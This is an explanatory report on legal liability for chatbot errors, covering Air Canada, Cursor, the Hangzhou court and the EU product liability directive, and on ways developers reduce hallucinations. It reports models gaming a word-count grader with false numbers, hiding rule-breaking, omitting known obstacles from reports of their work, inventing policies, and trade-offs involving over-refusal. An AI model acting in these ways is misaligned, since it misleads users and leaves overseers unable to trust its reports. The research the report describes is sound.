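Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price, applied six days later and was still asking for a partial refund in February. An Air Canada employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the refund.

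Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small disputes. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer.

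Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

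Air Canada's better argument was that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

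The decision is well known but narrow. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether such terms would protect the airline. Air Canada also did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so the error may not have come from a language model. The ruling does not bind other courts.

Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Suppose a shop's chatbot invents a $300 rebate on a $1,000 laptop. If the rebate were part of the contract, the shop would owe $300. In a misrepresentation claim, the buyer has to show a loss, and someone who paid $1,000 for a laptop worth $1,000 may not have one. Moffatt would have received about the same sum under either approach, because a passenger who knew the real rule could have applied before flying and paid the lower fare.

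### Cursor's login policy

An invented policy can cost a company money without any lawsuit. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. When they emailed customer support, "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist. After a user described the problem on Reddit and Hacker News, others reported cancelling their subscriptions. Goldman writes of a "wave of cancellations" but gives no number.

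Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* attributes the logouts to a software bug that appeared on slow connections. Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell apologised, promised to label AI-written support emails clearly, and said the developer who raised the issue had received a refund. The false explanation probably did more harm than the bug, because customers will often wait for a fix, but a policy they dislike gives them a reason to leave.

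### The promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese assistant about a vocational college in Yunnan. City News Service reports that he was helping a sibling apply. The assistant gave him false information about a campus and repeated it when he objected. It then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. The assistant admitted the error once Liang supplied the college's own admissions information, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

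The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025 and notes that the full judgment was not public when they wrote. The most detailed account is Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, from the People's Court Daily.

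The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model to set or communicate a promise of its own.
- Neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a promise that the model had generated at random.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the model wrote.

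Both rulings start from the idea that a chatbot is not a person. This left Air Canada with nobody else to blame, but in the Chinese company's case it meant that nobody had made a promise.

Liang could still have won compensation for the false information itself, so the court had to choose between fault and strict liability. It classed the assistant as a service, not a product, under China's rules on generative AI, so product liability didn't apply. According to Song and Wu, the judges found that such a service has no specific, fixed use and that there is no workable standard for inspecting its quality. The judges also reasoned that its answers are not usually highly dangerous, that the company can't sufficiently foresee or control them, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

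Companies arguably have some control over their chatbots' errors. A company can't predict each answer, but it can reduce errors through its choice of model, safeguards and permitted topics. Strict liability is meant to encourage this.

### What counted in the provider's favour

Under the fault rule, the court asked whether the company had taken reasonable care. It said a provider must screen strictly for content the law prohibits and use the technical measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate. The provider must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where important interests are at stake.

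The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval to improve its answers. According to CTILS, the company had also completed the national security filing required for its model and had several layers of safeguards. The court concluded that the company was not at fault.

The court also found no proof that Liang had lost anything. He said the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and spend time and money checking it, but the court decided that the error, which he had discovered himself, had not materially affected the application.

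According to CTILS, the court expected more of services in fields such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship. For ordinary questions, its test is fairly easy to pass, because a standing warning counts even if users ignore it, and a standard based on common industry practice requires nothing better than what competitors already do.

### Why a shop's own chatbot is different

Air Canada put a chatbot on its website to explain the airline's services. Customers had good reason to expect it to give the correct refund rules, and the airline had the correct rule on file. The airline could have tested the chatbot on bereavement fares, or had it show the official text instead of writing an answer. The maker of a general assistant can't take these steps for every college in China.

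The Hangzhou court's reasons would be much weaker in a case about a shop's chatbot. A shop that uses a chatbot to tell customers about refunds has arguably chosen to communicate its terms that way, and a customer who asks it about refunds is using it as the shop intended. But someone who persuades a car dealer's chatbot to offer a new car for a dollar would struggle to convince a court that they reasonably believed such an absurd offer.

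If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's refunds and got the same wrong answer, a claim against the airline would probably have failed, because the answer would not have come from the airline. OpenAI would have pointed to its warnings and to the airline's website. Moffatt would have lost the same money and had a much weaker claim to get it back.

### When the advertisement is the problem

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, including claims about a chatbot's accuracy, without proving that any particular answer hurt someone. In September 2024, it announced a case against DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers.

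In April 2025, the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent tests put its accuracy on general text at 53%, little better than chance. The order barred the company from making such claims without evidence.

Texas brought a similar case about hallucinations in 2024. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general said this was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

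All three companies had made claims that a regulator could check against evidence. A slogan about truth-seeking is much harder to test, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague. None of these cases established a right to compensation for someone who relied on a wrong answer.

### What the new European directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly applies strict liability for defective products to software, including AI systems. The Hangzhou court reached the opposite classification. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including free ones supplied as part of a business. Older products stay under the previous rules, though a substantial modification can turn one into a new product. A court may have to decide whether giving an existing assistant a new model is a substantial modification.

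Only individuals can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

| Damage | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | Poisoning |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognised | Depression that needs treatment |
| Property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work | A ruined boiler at home |
| Lost or corrupted data | Yes, unless used for work | Deleted family photographs |
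| Money alone | No | A missed refund or a bad investment |
| Privacy breaches or discrimination | No, not by themselves | Disclosure of a private address |

Compensation for a covered injury includes the financial losses that follow from it, such as medical bills and lost income. But the directive would not cover Moffatt's claim, because the only loss was money. For the same reason, it would not cover claims over the bad savings advice that Which? found in its tests.

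It is less clear whether a wrong answer can count as a defect. The directive's introduction says that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result under the old rules in *VI v KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have written minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. Mantrov, in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, summarises the principle that harmful contents do not make the newspaper itself a defective product.

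Unlike a newspaper, an assistant's software generates the words it presents. This counts against an argument an AI company could make, that its assistant's answer is also just advice. The directive's introduction says that software can cause damage when it runs, and that manufacturers remain liable if they design products that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that induces a user to harm themselves as an example of what the rules cover.

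The claimant's argument seems stronger when the software made up the dangerous advice than when it accurately quoted a dangerous web page. No court has yet decided this point under the new directive.

If courts accept such claims, a warning beneath the message box won't be enough to make an unsafe assistant legally safe. The test is the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a company can't use its terms to exclude liability. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, which would help claimants who can't see how a model works. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, courts may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

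A business that puts its own name on a supplier's software can count as the manufacturer, so a pharmacy could be liable for its chatbot's dosage advice. According to Inside Privacy, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws to implement the directive by August 2026, and eight other countries had published bills.

In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made some fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back. One Green member argued that we never call a product innovative when it causes harm, giving the example of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

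### Insurers and financial regulators

Some insurers want to avoid these risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. The exclusions therefore matter more to the pharmacy than to an airline facing a refund claim.

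Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when a system performs worse than expected. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% could trigger a payment, but one wrong answer would not. If the chatbot stayed at 95% and answered 100,000 questions, about 5,000 answers would be wrong, and the policy would not cover the claims they caused.

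Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to chatbots. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave customers inaccurate information. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has said it doesn't plan special rules for AI. It relies partly on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A British bank is responsible under this duty if its chatbot misstates the ISA limit, but the duty generally doesn't cover the same mistake by ChatGPT.

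Automated systems that act for customers could cause larger losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The new European directive wouldn't help the client recover those losses, because they are purely financial.

### What a customer can recover

| Place | A business's chatbot misstates its own terms | A general assistant gives false information |
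|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Money lost through reasonable reliance | The same claim is possible, but duty and reliance are harder to prove |
| China | Not settled by the Hangzhou case | Proven losses, if the provider was at fault |
| European Union | Remedies under national contract and consumer law | Financial losses only under national law; possibly injury, property damage and lost data under the new directive |
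| United States | Losses under state law on misrepresentation or deceptive practices | The same claims in principle, but warnings and contract terms are obstacles |

In the EU, consumers harmed by misleading commercial practices are entitled to remedies including compensation, a price reduction or cancellation of the contract. British bank customers can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order the bank to pay.

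A general assistant's terms may limit what an American user can recover. OpenAI's December 2024 terms cap its liability, where the law allows, at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who paid nothing and lost $5,000 after following an answer could therefore prove that OpenAI was at fault and still receive only $100.

Small losses are hard to pursue anywhere if the case costs more than the refund. Moffatt needed no lawyer and recovered the C$125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without it, the claim would have depended on Air Canada's records or on Moffatt's memory of a conversation from the day Moffatt's grandmother died.

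## What do companies do to reduce errors, and what does it cost?

Courts deal with a wrong answer after someone has relied on it, but developers can act earlier by training a model to decline doubtful questions, having it search and check before replying, or making it show how likely its answer is to be right. These measures prevent errors, but they take money and time, and some withhold answers that would have been right.

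### Training a model to decline

In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the results, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |

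Someone who switched to the newer model would get two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The later version of this comparison, in *Nature*, shows much the same tradeoff, which is worthwhile for most purposes.

GPT-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, declined to answer about half the questions. Of the 48 answers it gave, 22 were right and 26 were wrong. A random 48 of o4-mini's answers would have included about 12 right and 36 wrong, so the newer model could either answer more questions correctly or better identify which ones to decline. Still, more than half of its answers were wrong. Everyday questions are easier, so a user would see fewer errors and fewer refusals.

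Reasoning before answering may lead a model to decline more questions. Among the older models in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before they answer, declined more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help them recognise when they lacked an answer. But o4-mini also reasons before it answers, and it declined almost no questions.

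A developer can also reward a model for declining to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, the training program checks each answer and gives the model some reward for "I don't know". Changing the size of that reward changed the model's trade-off between right and wrong answers. Larger models lost the least performance.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this kind of control. Each trained model has one fixed rate of answering, and the paper cites recent studies in which models trained with different incentives ended up answering at similar rates. It proposes leaving the model unchanged and using a separate program to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The assistant shows only answers that score above a cut-off, so a company could use one model with a cut-off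 of 50% for film recommendations and 95% for drug doses. The method is only as reliable as the estimates, and a model that wrongly names Murakami every time may still get a high confidence score for that answer.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tests a gate that blocks a reply when a score passes a set limit, regardless of what the model has written. One of its tests used 100 questions with no supporting evidence and counted every answer as a hallucination, including true ones, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would get a perfect score. The test can show that the gate blocks replies when it should, but not that it lets correct answers through, which a useful gate must also do.

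### Searching and checking

The best evidence for searching by default comes from running the same model with and without web access, which isolates the effect of search better than comparing different models. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran.pages.dev, 2025) cites OpenAI documentation in which GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, down from 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.2's rate was lower still with web browsing switched on, though OpenAI chose the test.

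Search also brings in other people's errors. The French newspaper Les Echos found that the chatbot from the French AI company Mistral repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. According to Euronews (2025), Mistral said the problem involved assistants both with and without web search.

An assistant that depends on search also has to tell users when the search fails. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a task that normally requires search when the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting, which few people use. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs its safety tests at the lowest settings because these cover the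 vast majority of usage.

After a model drafts an answer, a second pass can look for mistakes. The drawbacks depend on the check. Asking a model the same question twice, and withholding the answer if the two responses differ, loses some right answers along with the wrong ones. Testing whether links open removes nearly all dead links without withholding any answers. Comparing each claim with the cited pages should catch more serious errors, but the model has to read those pages again.

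Developers pay $2 per million tokens that GPT-6.2 Sol reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Suppose a question is 200 tokens long, the fetched pages total 10,000 tokens, and the answer and the checker's report are 500 tokens each.

| Method | Cost of one answer | Cost of a billion answers |
|---|---|---|
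| Training alone | 0.5 cents | $5 million |
| With fetched pages | 2.5 cents | $25 million |
| With fetched pages and a second pass | 5.2 cents | $52 million |

These are OpenAI's prices, not its costs. They exclude search fees and hidden reasoning, and storing the pages between passes would make the second pass cheaper. But a tenfold difference matters to a company that offers its assistant for free, especially if most users can't see what the extra spending improved. The checks also make users wait longer for an answer.

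The cost of reducing errors is falling quickly. Pogorelec (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*, reports that GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model released in September 2026, run at higher effort settings, matched GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's factuality test at about a hundredth of the cost. Companies may now be able to afford checks that were too expensive for a free product in 2025.

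### Showing doubt

An assistant can also give its best answer and add that it is unsure. This is more useful than abstaining because the user still gets something to look up. The caveat helps only if its wording matches the model's real confidence.

Expressing doubt also makes an answer longer and less direct. OpenAI, however, tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for shorter, more direct answers in ChatGPT in an August update, according to *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026). By OpenAI's measurement, replies with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

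Shorter answers have fewer chances to contain an error, but shortening the answers would have had to remove at least two-thirds of the claims to produce a 68% fall on its own. The claims probably became more reliable too. The figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors came with any sign of doubt.

OpenAI also counts it as progress that GPT-6 Astra adds fewer "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" when answering harmless requests. Those are mostly warnings about sensitive subjects, and few users will miss them. But a developer who trains a model to drop needless warnings has to make sure it keeps the useful ones, such as "I couldn't confirm this dose".

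### Training a model to report its own mistakes

In December 2025, OpenAI announced an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls these reports confessions. The model writes its answer, then a separate report on whether it did what the user asked. Training scores the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the score for the answer.

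The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that had to meet word counts. It put a number such as "(12)" after each sentence, but the numbers were wrong. This would have fooled a grader who didn't count, but in its confession the model admitted that it had tried and failed to meet the counts. In stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it 4.4% of the time. As training made the model better at fooling a weak grader with its answers, its confessions became more accurate.

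That last result is the most promising, because it suggests that a model can learn to game a grader without learning to hide this in its confession. But confessions reveal faults without preventing them. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* notes that the experiments were fairly small, and that a more capable model might learn to seem honest in its confessions while still gaming the system.

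Confessions would help more with shortcuts than with ordinary factual errors. A model could report that it guessed a birthday, but if it has learned the wrong date, it can't report the error because nothing inside it marks the date as wrong. Confessions also help users only if users see them, and so far companies and auditors seem more likely to read them.

Newer models don't always report their failures better. In OpenAI's November tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to an OpenAI summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The tests covered work done for users, such as coding, but an assistant that doesn't mention a failed search leaves out the same kind of information.

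### Refusing whole subjects

Blocking a subject or a name is quick and needs no new training, but it is by far the crudest measure. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of every 100 questions about liver tests right. Blocking the subject prevents five errors but loses 95 right answers, while the selective abstention in OpenAI's comparison avoided 49 errors and lost two right answers. Blocking makes sense if one of the five errors could kill someone and the user has a better source. It makes much less sense for questions about who won an election.

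Testers disagree about how bad a refusal is. ODI prefers no advice about public services to bad advice. NewsGuard (2025) counts both repeating a false claim and refusing to discuss the news as failures. On such a measure, an assistant that replaced ten refusals with ten falsehoods would get the same score, although its users would be worse off. If a test counts only falsehoods, an assistant can pass it by refusing everything. Publishing the rates of falsehoods and refusals separately avoids both problems.

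### What the companies' own tests show

OpenAI measures factuality on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It removes identifying details, then checks whether the new model's reply contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The system card reports that GPT-6 Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains are largest at the fastest settings. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor, according to Pogorelec.

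Questions from real conversations make a better test than trivia, but these came from conversations in which a model had already made an error. OpenAI warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use. The selection also favours new models, because a new model with different weaknesses will do better on questions that older models got wrong, even if it makes just as many errors elsewhere. Because the test can include only errors that a user noticed, it leaves out the most convincing ones.

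Other companies choose different tests. Google, for example, prefers its own corrected version of SimpleQA. A fall in OpenAI's error rate on flagged conversations therefore can't be compared with the scores Google or Anthropic report for their own models. Comparing the companies' models requires a common test such as AA-Omniscience, though a closed-book test can't show whether Google's or Anthropic's search features work.

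Users' impressions sometimes contradict published benchmark results. 极客公园 reports that some developers who tried GPT-6.2 in November 2026 found it unstable and thought it hallucinated more, even though it had scored well on benchmarks. Complaints in the first hours after a release don't establish an error rate, but they are a reason to test the finished product on tasks its maker didn't choose.

### Do users want a cautious assistant?

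OpenAI and Google could already make their assistants more cautious by having them decline more questions, but they might lose users to assistants that answer. Some evidence supports this concern. People preferred sycophantic replies in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and respondents to a Reuters Institute survey were far more likely to give speed and ease than reliability as a reason for using AI. Refusals also disappeared from NewsGuard's audits, perhaps because companies believed that refusing drives users away, though web search explains at least part of the change.

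Other evidence suggests that accuracy helps sell AI assistants. OpenAI advertises lower error rates with its new models and describes factual accuracy as essential to an answer's usefulness. Users care enough about errors to flag them, and OpenAI builds its test from the flagged conversations. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, correctness had a very large effect on trust once people learned whether the answer was right.

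People reward a confident answer when they can't tell it is wrong, and they lose trust when they find out. The incentive to guess therefore depends on how often users discover errors, so it should be weak for programming and strong for questions about history or health. None of these experiments offered people a choice between an assistant that sometimes admits it doesn't know and one that always answers. A fair test would let people use both for several weeks, tell half of them which answers had been wrong, and then ask everyone which assistant they wanted to keep.

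Price makes the conflict worse. Van Weelie reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users in August 2026. The 68% improvement was for a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When both models moved to GPT-6 in September, free users could get only Luna, and only in the desktop app. Free users are also less likely to have a professional to ask instead.

### Who should check?

Full Fact argues that the public needs evidence from someone other than the companies, whose promises "must be tested against what the tools actually do". The head of Microsoft AI also supports independent audits, and told the BBC that there is now broad agreement on them. He said the auditors would have access to the companies' systems and report to regulators, academics and other outsiders, but would not be embedded in the companies.

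With access to real conversations, an auditor could measure the error rate in ordinary use. Full Fact can ask a chatbot 22 questions every day, but it can't see what other people ask. OpenAI can see real conversations but decides which ones to test and which results to publish. An auditor could draw a random sample of conversations, remove personal details and have experts grade the answers. Neither OpenAI's flagged conversations nor a list of trivia can provide that error rate. Giving an auditor access would reduce users' privacy, however, since people tell assistants about their health and money.

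The auditor's own incentives also matter. In The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI's co-founder complained that model companies are "essentially grading their own homework". But Forum AI is a start-up, and it graded the chatbots with its own AI model. When The Star asked for comment, Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, and the other three companies didn't comment. Anthropic's request was reasonable, because an audit is much more useful if the company can see which answers failed, provided the auditor then uses new questions so the company can't simply correct its answers to the old ones.

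In July 2026, at an event in Geneva alongside a United Nations meeting on AI, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies on the accuracy of AI-generated news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Its formal request there was for recognition of public service media as a "trust anchor", which would benefit its members but sets no accuracy standard and no penalty. The children's rights group 5Rights made a firmer demand, that developers show AI systems affecting children are safe, accurate and effective before they reach the market.

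An enforceable standard would have to specify the questions, the error rate and what counts as an error, and existing test results vary enormously with those choices. Requiring companies to publish audited results seems a better first step than setting a legal maximum error rate. Buyers could compare products, and if refusals appeared beside the errors, a company wouldn't be rewarded for refusing every difficult question. British rules are still far from this. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Full Fact's head of AI told an ODI event that the government's support for innovation means regulation currently rests on principles rather than detail.

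### Have public failures led to general fixes?

Companies have responded to most public failures by correcting one answer or changing one feature, as Google did with AI Mode and Apple did with its news summaries. Google's limits on satire and forum posts went further because they could prevent errors that nobody had reported yet, but they applied only to AI Overviews.

OpenAI's test on flagged conversations comes closer to a general remedy. It uses individual complaints to test every new model, and it counts new errors as well as the one the user reported. A company that only patched known answers would do well on the reported errors but poorly on new ones. GPT-6 Astra improved on both.

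The system card does not link that improvement to a particular scandal. The same gains could come from a more capable model, better search or training that discourages guessing, all of which OpenAI had other reasons to pursue. Public criticism probably has the most effect when it changes what a company measures. Complaints about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, exposed a missing test. NewsGuard audited chatbots every month for a year before it published results by company in August 2025. Euronews reports that Mistral's rate of false answers was 37% at both the start and the end of that year of audits.
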